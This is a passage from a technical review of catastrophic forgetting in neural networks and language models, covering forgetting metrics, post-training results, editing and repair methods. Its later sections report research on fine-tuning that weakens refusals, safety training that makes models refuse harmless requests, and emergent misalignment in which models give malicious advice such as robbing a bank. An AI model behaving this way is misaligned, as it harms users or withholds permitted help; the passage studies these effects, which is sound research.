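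Suppose a network learns to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, and then 8 and 9. When shown a 0 after this training, it produces logits of 3 for "0", 1 for "1", 5 for "8" and 4 for "9". A task-incremental test limits the choice to 0 or 1, so the network gets it right. A class-incremental test allows all four digits, so the network answers "8", which has the highest logit. The same network could therefore score 100% on old digits in one test and 0% in the other. In a domain-incremental version, the network would label each digit as even or odd. Both answers appear in both stages of training, so the second stage doesn't push either answer down merely for being absent.

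The accuracy from random guessing also differs between settings. With ten digits split into five pairs, guessing gives 50% in the task- and domain-incremental settings but only 10% in the class-incremental one. A method that reaches 80% in one setting may therefore be much better or much worse than one that reaches 80% in another.

Language models don't fit neatly into any of the three settings. They choose from one vocabulary with no task label, as in the class-incremental setting, but the prompt usually indicates which task is wanted.

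Even within one setting, a forgetting score depends heavily on which task comes next. Bell and Lawrence (2021), in *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, used methods from experimental psychology to show this in small networks. Their networks sorted images of stripes by how closely the stripes were spaced. When the second task moved the dividing line between "close" and "wide", training on it raised the loss on the first task from 0.087 to 1.412. When the second task kept the same dividing line and changed only the angle of the stripes, the loss on the first task rose from 0.076 to 0.079.

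They then kept the first task fixed and drew 30 second tasks at random. Some caused severe forgetting and others almost none, so how well a network resists forgetting also depends on the second task. The size of the largest entry in the gradient at the first step of the new task was a good predictor of how severe the forgetting would be. This measurement takes little compute and can serve as a warning, but it doesn't identify which old behaviour is at risk.

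### The same average with different answers

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it gets 60 of those 800 wrong but correctly answers 60 others that it used to miss. Its score is still 80%, so backward transfer is zero. The change may not matter if the questions are interchangeable examples of one skill, such as recognising cats. But if they test separate facts, someone who relied on one of the 60 lost facts isn't helped by the model learning a different one.

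*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the two kinds of change separately. Forgetting is the share of all questions whose answers go from right to wrong, and backward transfer is the share whose answers go from wrong to right. In the example, both are 6%. The change in accuracy equals backward transfer minus forgetting, so accuracy alone can't show how large either one is.

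Most such tests are multiple choice, so some of these flips are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. With accuracy a, the share of lucky correct answers is then (1 − a)/(k − 1). They estimate the share of right-to-wrong flips due to chance as

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and subtract it from the raw share. They subtract the same amount from backward transfer, so the net change in accuracy normally stays as it was. With four options and 80% accuracy before and after, the correction is 0.067 × 0.2, or 1.3 percentage points, which leaves 4.7% forgotten. (Their own example, in which accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and raw forgetting is 10%, comes out at 8% by this formula, not the "about 6%" they print.)

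This correction looks too small if the model guesses afresh each time. A model with 80% accuracy on 1,000 four-option questions reliably answers 733 and guesses on the other 267, getting 67 right and 200 wrong. If it took the test again with its knowledge unchanged, it would miss about 50 of the 67 it had guessed correctly (75%) and get about 50 of the 200 it had missed right (25%). About 50 questions would therefore flip each way without any forgetting, but the formula removes only 13 of the 50 apparent losses. It removes too few because it multiplies the 67 lucky guesses by the model's overall error rate on the second test, 20%, when a model that still had to guess would miss 75% of them.

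Real models tend to repeat their guesses, so the error in practice is probably smaller. Harmon and colleagues found little sign that INTELLECT-2, one of the models they tested, had changed during its extra training. After the correction, it showed 1.3% forgotten and 1.4% gained, whereas completely fresh guessing on four-option questions would have left about 3%. Differences of a percentage point or so between models therefore don't mean much. An engineer can measure this noise by giving the unchanged model the same test twice and counting the flips.

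### What post-training does to language models

Post-training is what developers do to a language model after its initial training on general text, such as teaching it to follow instructions or reason step by step. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with the versions they started from, using 12 public benchmarks that cover close to 100 subject areas. Every model wrote out its reasoning before choosing an answer. For models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, the prompts also included a few worked examples to show the format.

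The table gives results for some of these models as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing. The last column shows the share of answers each model truly knew beforehand, which is the most it could have forgotten.

| Extra training | Model | Forgotten | Gained | Known before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, as general text | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| Mathematics, as general text | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 60.4 |
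| Following instructions | Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 58.6 |
| Following instructions | Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 54.5 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 8.7 | 14.3 | 50.1 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
| Reasoning about code, large dataset | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 62.4 |
| Mathematics, large dataset | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 54.5 |

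Llama 3.1 is the clearest case of an average that stayed steady while individual answers changed. Instruction tuning changed its overall score by less than a point, but about one question in nine went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. The balance of gains and losses varied by subject. The model gained 19.3% and lost 7.3% in mathematics, but gained 3.9% and lost 25.3% in the group labelled "culture".

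That last figure deserves some suspicion. The culture group consists of only two subtests, on the plausibility of sentences about sport and on film recommendations. The "knowledge" group, which also showed large losses, includes a test of counting objects. Harmon and colleagues also grouped subtests partly because they showed similar trends in forgetting, which tends to produce groups with spikes in forgetting.

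They conclude that ordinary post-training causes much less forgetting than laboratory studies of sequential training had suggested. This seems right for broad datasets but not for narrow ones. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its starting model's knowledge, at least by this measure.

But the measure also counts a correct answer as wrong when it is badly presented. Some code-trained models gave a number where the test required a letter, or buried the answer inside a Python program. In one comparison, Harmon and colleagues took models trained further on code or mathematics and tested them with and without the worked examples. Forgetting appeared large without the examples and much smaller with them, even though the weights were the same. They caution that their forgetting score may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge rather than the loss of it.

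### Model size and training length

Findings before 2025 conflicted on whether larger models forget less. Harmon and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ramasesh and others in which larger pretrained networks forgot less, and a later study by Luo and colleagues in which larger language models forgot more, across a range of 1 to 7 billion parameters. A larger model usually knows more to begin with, so it has more to forget. The table therefore divides what each Qwen2.5 model forgot by what it knew, using Harmon and colleagues' figures.

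| Parameters | Training on code: share of all questions forgotten | Share of known answers | Instruction tuning: share of all questions forgotten | Share of known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6.8% | 13% | 8.5% | 17% |
| 7 billion | 7.6% | 13% | 8.2% | 14% |
| 14 billion | 8.0% | 11% | 8.0% | 11% |
| 32 billion | 6.4% | 9% | 6.7% | 9% |

For training on code, the plain share forgotten rises with model size and then falls, so someone who tested only the three smaller models would conclude that forgetting gets worse with size. As a share of what the model knew, forgetting declines with size in both cases.

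One reason may be spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters could hold at most about three megabytes. They trained one that size on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. Even with a penalty for changing its predictions on old text, it could learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with the same kind of penalty, improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

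They also trained small models on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving, and no mixture gave a low loss on both languages. A saturated model doesn't have the capacity for both, so changing the order of training can't give it a low loss on both. McCloskey and Cohen's addition network, by contrast, had enough capacity for both of its sets of facts.

When Marek and colleagues held model size fixed, longer original training led to more forgetting. When they trained models of different sizes to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. In both experiments they aimed to fine-tune every model to the same loss on Spanish, because a model that learned less Spanish would otherwise appear to retain English better. With a strong penalty, some small or heavily trained models did not reach that loss within 100 passes through the data.

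In another experiment, they expressed the damage in terms of the original training. A score of 90% means the fine-tuned model does as well on old text as one trained on 10% fewer tokens. This is easier to interpret than a rise in loss because the engineer can see how much of the original training was, in effect, lost.

Many of these models are tiny, and it isn't clear how close a large commercial model gets to saturation. But developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a small one for a long time, in some cases on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter. Those models probably have the least spare capacity.

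### Learning rates and optimisers

Optimisers also differ in how much forgetting they cause, as the comparison of Adam with plain gradient descent showed. In *Understanding Forgetting in Artificial Neural Networks*, Ashley (2020) found significant differences between four optimisers in small networks, using several measures of forgetting.

Marek and colleagues tested how forgetting in language models depends on the learning rate, both in fine-tuning and in the original training, whose rate fine-tuning studies usually take as given. They trained models at various rates until all had the same loss on English, then fine-tuned them at various rates to the same loss on Spanish. Models forgot least when the original rate was high and the fine-tuning rate was low. They relate the benefit of a high original rate to earlier findings that high rates lead training to flatter regions, where moving the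 parameters changes the loss less.

Lowering the learning rate during fine-tuning reduces forgetting only up to a point. Once the steps are small enough, halving the rate doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same loss, and the model forgets just as much.

Some of the damage from a high learning rate may be temporary. In Palit and colleagues' Transformers, a higher learning rate caused a larger early loss of old facts, but this part of the forgetting largely reversed as training continued. An engineer who compares two learning rates after a few dozen steps could be comparing temporary losses.

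### What it would mean for knowledge to be erased

Psychologists have long distinguished between what a person has stored in memory and what the person can retrieve at a given moment. In a neural network, knowledge is erased if the weights no longer contain it, and unreachable if the weights still contain it but the usual inputs no longer bring it out. Zheng and colleagues (2025) call the second kind of loss "spurious forgetting" in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*.

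Whether the knowledge was erased or only became unreachable affects what to do next. If it is still in the network, a small correction may bring it back, which is a problem for anyone who wanted it gone, such as a developer trying to remove dangerous information. If it was erased, only the old data or an old copy of the weights can restore it.

If one of the tests described below recovers the knowledge without supplying it, the knowledge must have survived. A single failed test cannot prove erasure, because the test may have been too weak to find the knowledge, but the case for erasure gets stronger if several tests fail.

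The same doubt applies to gains in accuracy. Palit and colleagues found that in the first 25 to 30 steps of fine-tuning OLMo 2 1B, its accuracy on 422 old facts rose from 87% to about 93%, although none of those facts was in the new data. Before fine-tuning, the model got 54 of the facts wrong. For 47 of these, it already ranked the correct answer above every other possible answer, but ranked some continuation that wasn't an answer higher still. All the facts it newly got right were among those 47, so accuracy rose because the model became readier to give an answer, not because it gained new knowledge.

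### Relearning speed

In the 1880s, Ebbinghaus tested his own memory by learning a list, waiting until he could no longer recite it, and measuring how much less effort it took to relearn. Psychologists call this reduction in effort "savings", and Hetherington and Seidenberg found savings in their addition network.

Ashley used relearning time as a standard measure. The network learned to tell ones from twos, then threes from fours, and then went through both tasks again. Comparing the lengths of the first and third phases shows how much faster the network learned the ones and twos the second time. Splitting a set of digits into phases this way reduced both the relearning time and the total learning time, so the second task had not simply reversed the effects of the first.

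But a network may also relearn ones and twos quickly because training on threes and fours gave it good detectors for lines and curves, which would help it learn any digit. The comparison should therefore include material of the same kind that the network has never seen. Suppose ones and twos took 100 steps to learn at first and take 20 now, while a new pair of equal difficulty takes 60. General improvement then accounts for 40 of the 80 steps saved, and only the other 40 are evidence that something specific to ones and twos survived.

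Slow relearning is harder to interpret, because the knowledge may have been erased or the optimiser may be working from a poor starting point. Relearning also changes the weights, so an engineer should do it on a copy of the network.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's hidden representations while the network stays frozen. To test for forgetting, an engineer feeds old inputs to the fine-tuned network, records the activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict the old answers from them. The probe's score on examples it wasn't trained on shows how much of the old distinction is still present at that layer.

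Palit and colleagues cite several studies in which probes recovered old tasks that the network's own outputs no longer solved. This pattern, known as shallow forgetting, would be expected if most of the damage were in the last layer. Masip and colleagues' image classifier seems to have been different, since rebuilding its output heads did little to improve performance on most of its old tasks. However, their method doesn't train the new heads on labelled examples as a probe would, and a probe might have recovered more.

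The main objection to probes is that they can learn the old task themselves. Given enough labelled images of cats and dogs, a probe may learn to tell them apart using features that the network has for other reasons. A high score then shows that cats and dogs are easy to separate at that layer, which might have been true before the network learned about them. A sensible control is to train the same probe on a network that never learned the old task. If the probe scores 85% there and 90% on the fine-tuned network, little of the 90% is evidence of memory.

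Arbitrary facts avoid this problem. If a network learned invented birthplaces for 2,000 invented people, an engineer can train the probe on 1,000 of them and test it on the others. Nothing about the first thousand reveals where the rest were born, so any score above chance has to come from the network.

Even then, the probe shows only that the information reaches a certain layer. The network may no longer be able to use that information, and to the user it has still forgotten.

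### Changed prompts

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha et al., 2024) argues that fine-tuning skews how a model infers which task a prompt calls for, rather than removing its ability to do other tasks. On this view, a model fine-tuned on medical questions may fail to write a limerick because it treats the request as another medical question. A prompt that looks less like the fine-tuning data should then restore the ability, and Kotha and colleagues found that changing the prompt can restore lost capabilities.

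Changing the prompt is the most direct of the tests, because it leaves the weights alone and trains no probe. If a new prompt works without containing the answer, the model still had the ability. Harmon and colleagues found similar evidence when a few worked examples removed much of the apparent loss in their specialised models. The examples might themselves teach the model something, so a useful control is to give the same prompt to a model that never had the ability.

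Failure proves very little, as there are always more prompts to try.

The test also makes little sense for what a model does by default, which is what benchmarks of truthfulness and safety measure. Harmon and colleagues left out those benchmarks whenever a comparison included a base model, because worked examples would bias the answers. If a model used to refuse requests for help with a burglary and now does so only when the prompt contains three examples of refusals, it may well have kept the ability to refuse, but it has lost the behaviour its developer wanted.

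### Brief retraining on a few old items

Zheng and colleagues trained language models on invented biographies, one set after another, and found that brief training on a few old examples could undo much of the apparent forgetting. They interpret the loss as one of "task alignment", meaning roughly that the model no longer applied what it knew to the old kind of question.

To show that forgotten knowledge survived, a retraining experiment has to test old items that were not in the retraining set. If an engineer retrains a model on 20 people's birthplaces and it then recalls another thousand, the 20 can't have taught it the others. The evidence is weaker for a skill such as addition, because a few examples may be enough to relearn the rule from scratch. Forgotten associations can also come back when a network learns unrelated ones, as *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1996) described.

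Palit and colleagues also tried mixing a few of their smallest model's 128 old facts into the new training from the start. Including 16 of them raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%. By the end of training the benefit was much smaller, with accuracy at 62% with the 16 facts and 54% without them. This fits their account of two kinds of damage, in which including a few old facts can counteract a shift that all the old facts share but does little for an old fact that has been worn away individually.

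Timing matters because brief retraining soon after a collapse might recover nearly all of the lost performance and suggest that forgetting is mostly spurious, while the same test much later could leave a good deal unrecovered.

### Repairing the weights afterwards

An engineer who has kept the original model can also try to remove the harmful part of the change. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a method that needs only the two sets of weights. For each matrix, take the change that fine-tuning made and split it, as Palit and colleagues did, into pieces with strengths s_i:

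Δ = W_tuned − W_base = Σ_i s_i u_i v_iᵀ

Abro and Tahir assume that the few strong pieces contain what the network learned for the new task, and that the many weak ones are noise from training on small random batches, which doesn't help the new task but can disturb old ones. They delete every piece below a threshold and add the rest back to the original weights. The threshold comes from a statistical result on the best cut between signal and noise, and for a square matrix it is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the strengths were 10, 6, 1.2, 1 and 0.9, the median would be 1.2 and the threshold about 3.4, so they would keep only the first two pieces.

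Researchers fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, separately on each of seven tasks and tested the 14 resulting models on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 combinations of model and benchmark, 55 improved by at least three percentage points, 30 got worse by at least as much, and 41 changed by less. However, 13 of the 14 fine-tuned models collapsed on at least one benchmark.

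Abro and Tahir score a repair on the accidental gains it preserves as well as the damage it undoes, because restoring the original weights would undo all the damage but lose every gain. If a benchmark falls from 70 to 50 during fine-tuning and the repair raises it to 66, they count 80% of the damage as healed. They calculate the share of accidental gains preserved in the same way.

| Repair | Damage healed | Accidental gains preserved | Target-task score kept |
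|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting weak pieces (DG-Hard) | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Blending old and new weights (WiSE-FT) | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| Pruning individual weight changes (FAPM) | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

Blending shrinks the whole change evenly, without targeting the harmful part, yet it repaired nearly as much damage as deleting the weak pieces. Much of the recovery may therefore come simply from moving back towards the original model. DG-Hard's main advantage is that it keeps more of the gains.

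Blending doesn't always work. When Harmon and colleagues mixed Qwen2.5-Coder with the model it came from, performance got worse even with a small share of the old weights. A mixture involving OpenThinker3 often repeated words and never reached an answer. A third model, OpenThinker, improved slightly. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the weights had moved too far apart in the failed cases. This is plausible because those models had much more extra training than is usual in studies of blending.

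These repairs are limited evidence about erasure because they put back some of the original weights, which contain the old knowledge. A successful repair shows that one set of weights can hold both the new skill and the old ones, but not that the fine-tuned weights still held the old ones by themselves. Better evidence for that comes from the runs in which Palit and colleagues' models recovered old facts while training only on new ones, because the old facts could only have come from the fine-tuned weights.

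A successful repair also may not show which part of the change did the damage. Abro and Tahir keep the strongest pieces and delete the weak ones. Palit and colleagues restored old facts in OLMo by deleting only the strongest piece of each matrix's change, about 15% of its squared size, and keeping the rest. The two edits are almost exact opposites, yet both worked on the models tested. Perhaps the strongest piece does most of the harm soon after fine-tuning on a narrow set of facts, and noise matters more after other kinds of training, but nobody has yet run both edits on the same models.

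## Unrelated behaviour that changes when a language model is fine-tuned or edited

Further training can make a language model more willing to help with fraud, more likely to refuse a harmless question, or malicious on subjects that the new data never mentioned. Researchers disagree about how to interpret these changes. They may be accidental, because two unrelated functions share parameters and an update for one disturbs the other. Or the model may have generalised, because the new data and the changed behaviour share a feature, such as a willingness to give reckless advice, and training strengthened that feature wherever it applies.

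Both count as interference, and by the first-order rule both require overlapping gradients. The dispute is about why the gradients overlap. The two readings predict different things:

| Question | If the overlap is accidental | If the behaviours share a feature |
|---|---|---|
| Which unrelated inputs change? | Any that depend on the same parameters, whatever they mean | Those on which the feature is active |
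| In which direction? | No consistent one, so mostly towards errors | The direction the new data taught |
| What if nearly the same text implies a different intention? | About the same change | A much smaller change |
| Can good examples from another subject reverse it? | Not reliably | Yes |

### Editing a single fact

Factual editing is the easiest case to analyse because a formula gives its side effects. An editing method changes a fact by altering the model's weights directly, without a long training run. Meng and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in 2022, and followed it with MEMIT, which edits many facts at once.

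ROME treats one matrix W in an MLP layer as a store that turns keys into values. The key is the vector of activations that enters the matrix when the model reads the subject of a sentence, and the value is the vector that comes out. Suppose an engineer wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME computes the tower's key k\* by averaging over several texts that mention it. It then searches for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Rome", and changes W so that k\* produces v\*:

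ΔW = (v\* − W k\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from ordinary text, so it records which directions those keys use most. Among all the changes that give k\* its new value, this one disturbs the values of ordinary keys least, measured by squared size. The output for any other key k changes by

ΔW k = (v\* − W k\*) × (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k\*ᵀ C⁻¹ k\*)

The fraction is the activation overlap again, except that C⁻¹ discounts directions common in ordinary text. Take k\* = (1, 1), and suppose ordinary keys have an average square of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second. With plain gradient descent, the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) would each receive 50% of the change. With ROME, (1, 0) receives 1% and (0, 1) receives 99%. The edit therefore spreads mainly to keys that share the unusual directions of the tower's key. The engineer wants the edit to affect other mentions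 of the tower, but not another landmark with a similar key.

MEMIT puts the keys of all the new facts into one table K₁ and the changes they need into another, R. It divides the work among several layers, and in each one adds

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is C multiplied by a weight that says how much the old keys matter. MEMIT doesn't insist on the exact new values, but trades errors on the new facts against disturbance to the old ones.

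Researchers test the specificity of an edit on neighbouring facts. If the edit changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, they ask the model where other things in Paris are, such as the Louvre, and count how often it still gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome". Neighbouring facts are worth testing because their keys are probably similar to the edited fact's. But the test is lenient, since a model can pass even if the probability of "Paris" falls from 60% to 10%, as long as "Rome" stays lower. The test also leaves out behaviour unrelated to the edit, such as arithmetic.

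Small side effects can add up over many edits. If each edit changes an unrelated output by 0.1% of its size, 5,000 edits change it by about 7% if the changes have random directions and by 500% if they all have the same direction. The ROME formula doesn't specifically protect earlier edits, because its matrix C describes ordinary text. Null-space editing further restricts each update to directions orthogonal to a chosen set of old keys.

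*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied several editing methods repeatedly to the same model. ROME and MEMIT held up best, but even with these the model gradually forgot earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. It then abruptly lost all coherence and could no longer recall edited facts, do other tasks or take further edits.

The abrupt collapse seems to have been caused largely by a bug in the code, at least for ROME. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) found that the original implementation sometimes produced a "disabling edit", a single huge weight change that immediately degraded performance. With a corrected implementation, the changes were orders of magnitude smaller, and the language model GPT-J kept its general abilities through 5,000 edits. Gradual loss is harder to attribute to a bug, because the formula itself predicts it.

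Of the cases here, editing best fits the view that these changes are accidental. An edit that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may also make it place the Louvre there, because the Louvre's key resembles the tower's. The tower's new location gives no reason to change the Louvre's.

### Repairing a combination of skills

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied a different kind of small edit. Each skill was stored as a soft prompt, a block of 20 learned vectors placed before the input, and the model itself stayed frozen. One skill shifts a string of digits to the left, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, turning that result into 66747328.

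The models could rarely apply two skills at once, even when each skill worked alone. With both skills' blocks in one prompt, none of the seven models tested averaged more than 7.6% accuracy. When the model applied one skill and then received its own output with the other skill's block, accuracy was between 88.2% and 100%.

The researchers then repaired failing pairs by training one of the two blocks on eight examples of the combination. Accuracy on the combination rose, but accuracy on the edited skill alone was only 0.9 to 23.0% (medians over pairs). When training also included the skill's original task on the same inputs, accuracy on that skill stayed at 88.9 to 99.0%. That version used twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from rehearsal itself. Higher accuracy on the combination didn't show whether the original skill had survived.

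Unsurprisingly, an edit to 20 vectors damages what else those vectors do. It's harder to tell whether the damage is accidental, because accuracy doesn't show what the wrong answers were. If the model now gave the combination's answer when using the edited skill alone, that would be overgeneralisation.

In another experiment from the same study, the researchers trained skills next to frozen partner skills until the pairs worked together, with median accuracies of 98.0% and 95.3% on two models. They then replaced each partner with another block that did the same job with at least 90% accuracy on its own. The pairs' accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. The skills had apparently adapted to their partners' particular vectors rather than to what the partners did, which looks more like accidental coupling than a shared feature. Attempts to locate the cause inside the models didn't find a common mechanism.

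### Safety training weakened by harmless data

Developers train most public language models to refuse dangerous requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken these refusals. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over public collections of instructions and responses, then gave them 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of responses with the worst rating, with the unmodified model under the same system prompt as the control.

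| Model | Harmless data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. More passes through the data didn't necessarily do so, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently more vulnerable than other categories, in both models and with every dataset. Adding 250 examples of safe responses to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better (22.1%).

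Qi and colleagues offered two possible explanations, which roughly match the two readings. The model may forget its safety training, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that training for one weakens the other. All five rates rose, as the second explanation predicts, but this is weak evidence because the rates started so close to zero that almost any damage to refusals would have raised them.

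Some harmless examples weaken a model's safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He and others weakened safety by fine-tuning on ordinary examples whose representations or gradients resembled those of harmful data. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tend to weaken safety most, and training on school mathematics problems also made Llama-2 less safe. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar effect in three models that take spoken input. Fine-tuning on harmless recordings chosen for their similarity to harmful ones raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

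These results are consistent with the first-order rule, but neither reading explains them neatly. Unlike instructions for fraud, a bulleted list of party games involves no bad intention, though the two may share a feature if the model represents both as requests for a list of steps.

Fine-tuning lowers the probability of tokens that are absent from the training responses, which probably also makes the model refuse less often. Nearly every response in a dataset like Alpaca complies with the request, so the words that open a refusal hardly occur.

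### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests often makes it refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as "How to kill a python process". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* studied this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The training data had 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The training made the models much safer, but all three then refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

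To find out why, the researchers estimated the kernel between 25 harmful requests, 25 that only sounded harmful, and 25 ordinary ones. The kernel between the harmful and harmful-sounding requests was large from the start and stayed fairly stable during training, so repeated training on refusals kept raising the probability of refusal for both. These averages come from few prompts and measure only the kernel's size, not the direction of its effects.

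The study also intervened on the kernel, which makes its explanation more convincing. Before safety training, the researchers trained roughly the lower half of each network to represent harmful and harmful-sounding requests differently. This contrastive step lowered the kernel between the two kinds of request. For comparison, they trained another copy of each model on the same harmful-sounding requests, paired with proper answers, during ordinary safety training. The table shows how many harmful-sounding requests each version answered on OR-Bench, a test set that none of them had trained on, with the share of safe responses to harmful requests in brackets.

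| Model | Ordinary safety training | With harmful-sounding examples added | With the contrastive step first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% (72%) | 69% (77%) | 83% (81%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% (95%) | 53% (95%) | 71% (94%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% (93%) | 59% (91%) | 85% (91%) |

The contrastive step did some harm, for instance lowering Llama-3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge from 45% to 39%. The step must have changed other things besides the kernel, so the result doesn't fully isolate the kernel's effect, but a lower kernel did go with less spreading, as the theory predicts.

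Over-refusal looks like generalisation through a feature that is too coarse. The model treats "kill" as a sign of danger, and training teaches it to refuse any request with that sign. Unlike in the safety-loss experiments, the outputs could have shifted a lot in either direction, and they shifted towards refusal, the behaviour being trained.

That doesn't explain everything in these runs. Early in training, the probability of refusal also rose to about 10% for a harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms. This resembles the common shift that Palit and colleagues found, in which new examples at first move the outputs for all inputs together.

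### Narrow data that produce broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is the most disputed case. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates they found as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. In the control, nearly identical code was presented as material for a security course, and the broad misbehaviour largely disappeared. If the code itself had disturbed unrelated functions by accident, its stated purpose should have made little difference.

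Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the subjects, but not after training on correct ones. One model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

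Forgotten safety training can't be the main cause of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree.

Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on Betley and colleagues' two sets of code but did not reproduce the original control result. The insecure code produced misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases, and the educational version, which served as the control, did so in 4.5 to 8.0%. Both rates are low, so this may only mean that insecure code has a weak effect on a model of that size, but the strongest argument for generalisation still depends on results from other models.

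*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) reports that experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict emergent misalignment, which is a reason to be wary of any explanation that makes it sound inevitable.

### Looking for the shared feature

Wang and colleagues looked for a shared feature inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into many features, each with its own direction. They tested the 1,000 features that had strengthened most during fine-tuning and found ten that strongly controlled misbehaviour. The most effective one is active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers.

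Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate such characters during its original training. Such a character would give wrong advice, so strengthening the feature lowers the loss on wrong advice and also brings out the character's other habits. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature to a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. The web documents that best matched the features were stories about villains and domination.

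Adding a feature shows that it can cause misbehaviour, but fine-tuning might cause misbehaviour in another way. Nadaf tested this by removing the suspected feature during fine-tuning. To find the feature, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same responses after two different system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions, which already overlapped strongly across four unrelated subjects before any fine-tuning on bad data.

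Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice lowered the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. However, the model also stopped learning the bad advice it was being trained on. This shows that the narrow and broad behaviours depend on the same directions, but the removal may have worked by making bad advice of any kind impossible to learn. Removing the directions only after fine-tuning cut the misbehaviour by about a third.

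A model can learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that give bad medical advice but behave normally on other subjects. The researchers trained them with a penalty for changing their answers on those other subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) found the broad solution more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. As with McCloskey and Cohen's addition network, there is a setting of the weights that keeps the old behaviour, but ordinary training doesn't favour it.

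### Which prompts change most

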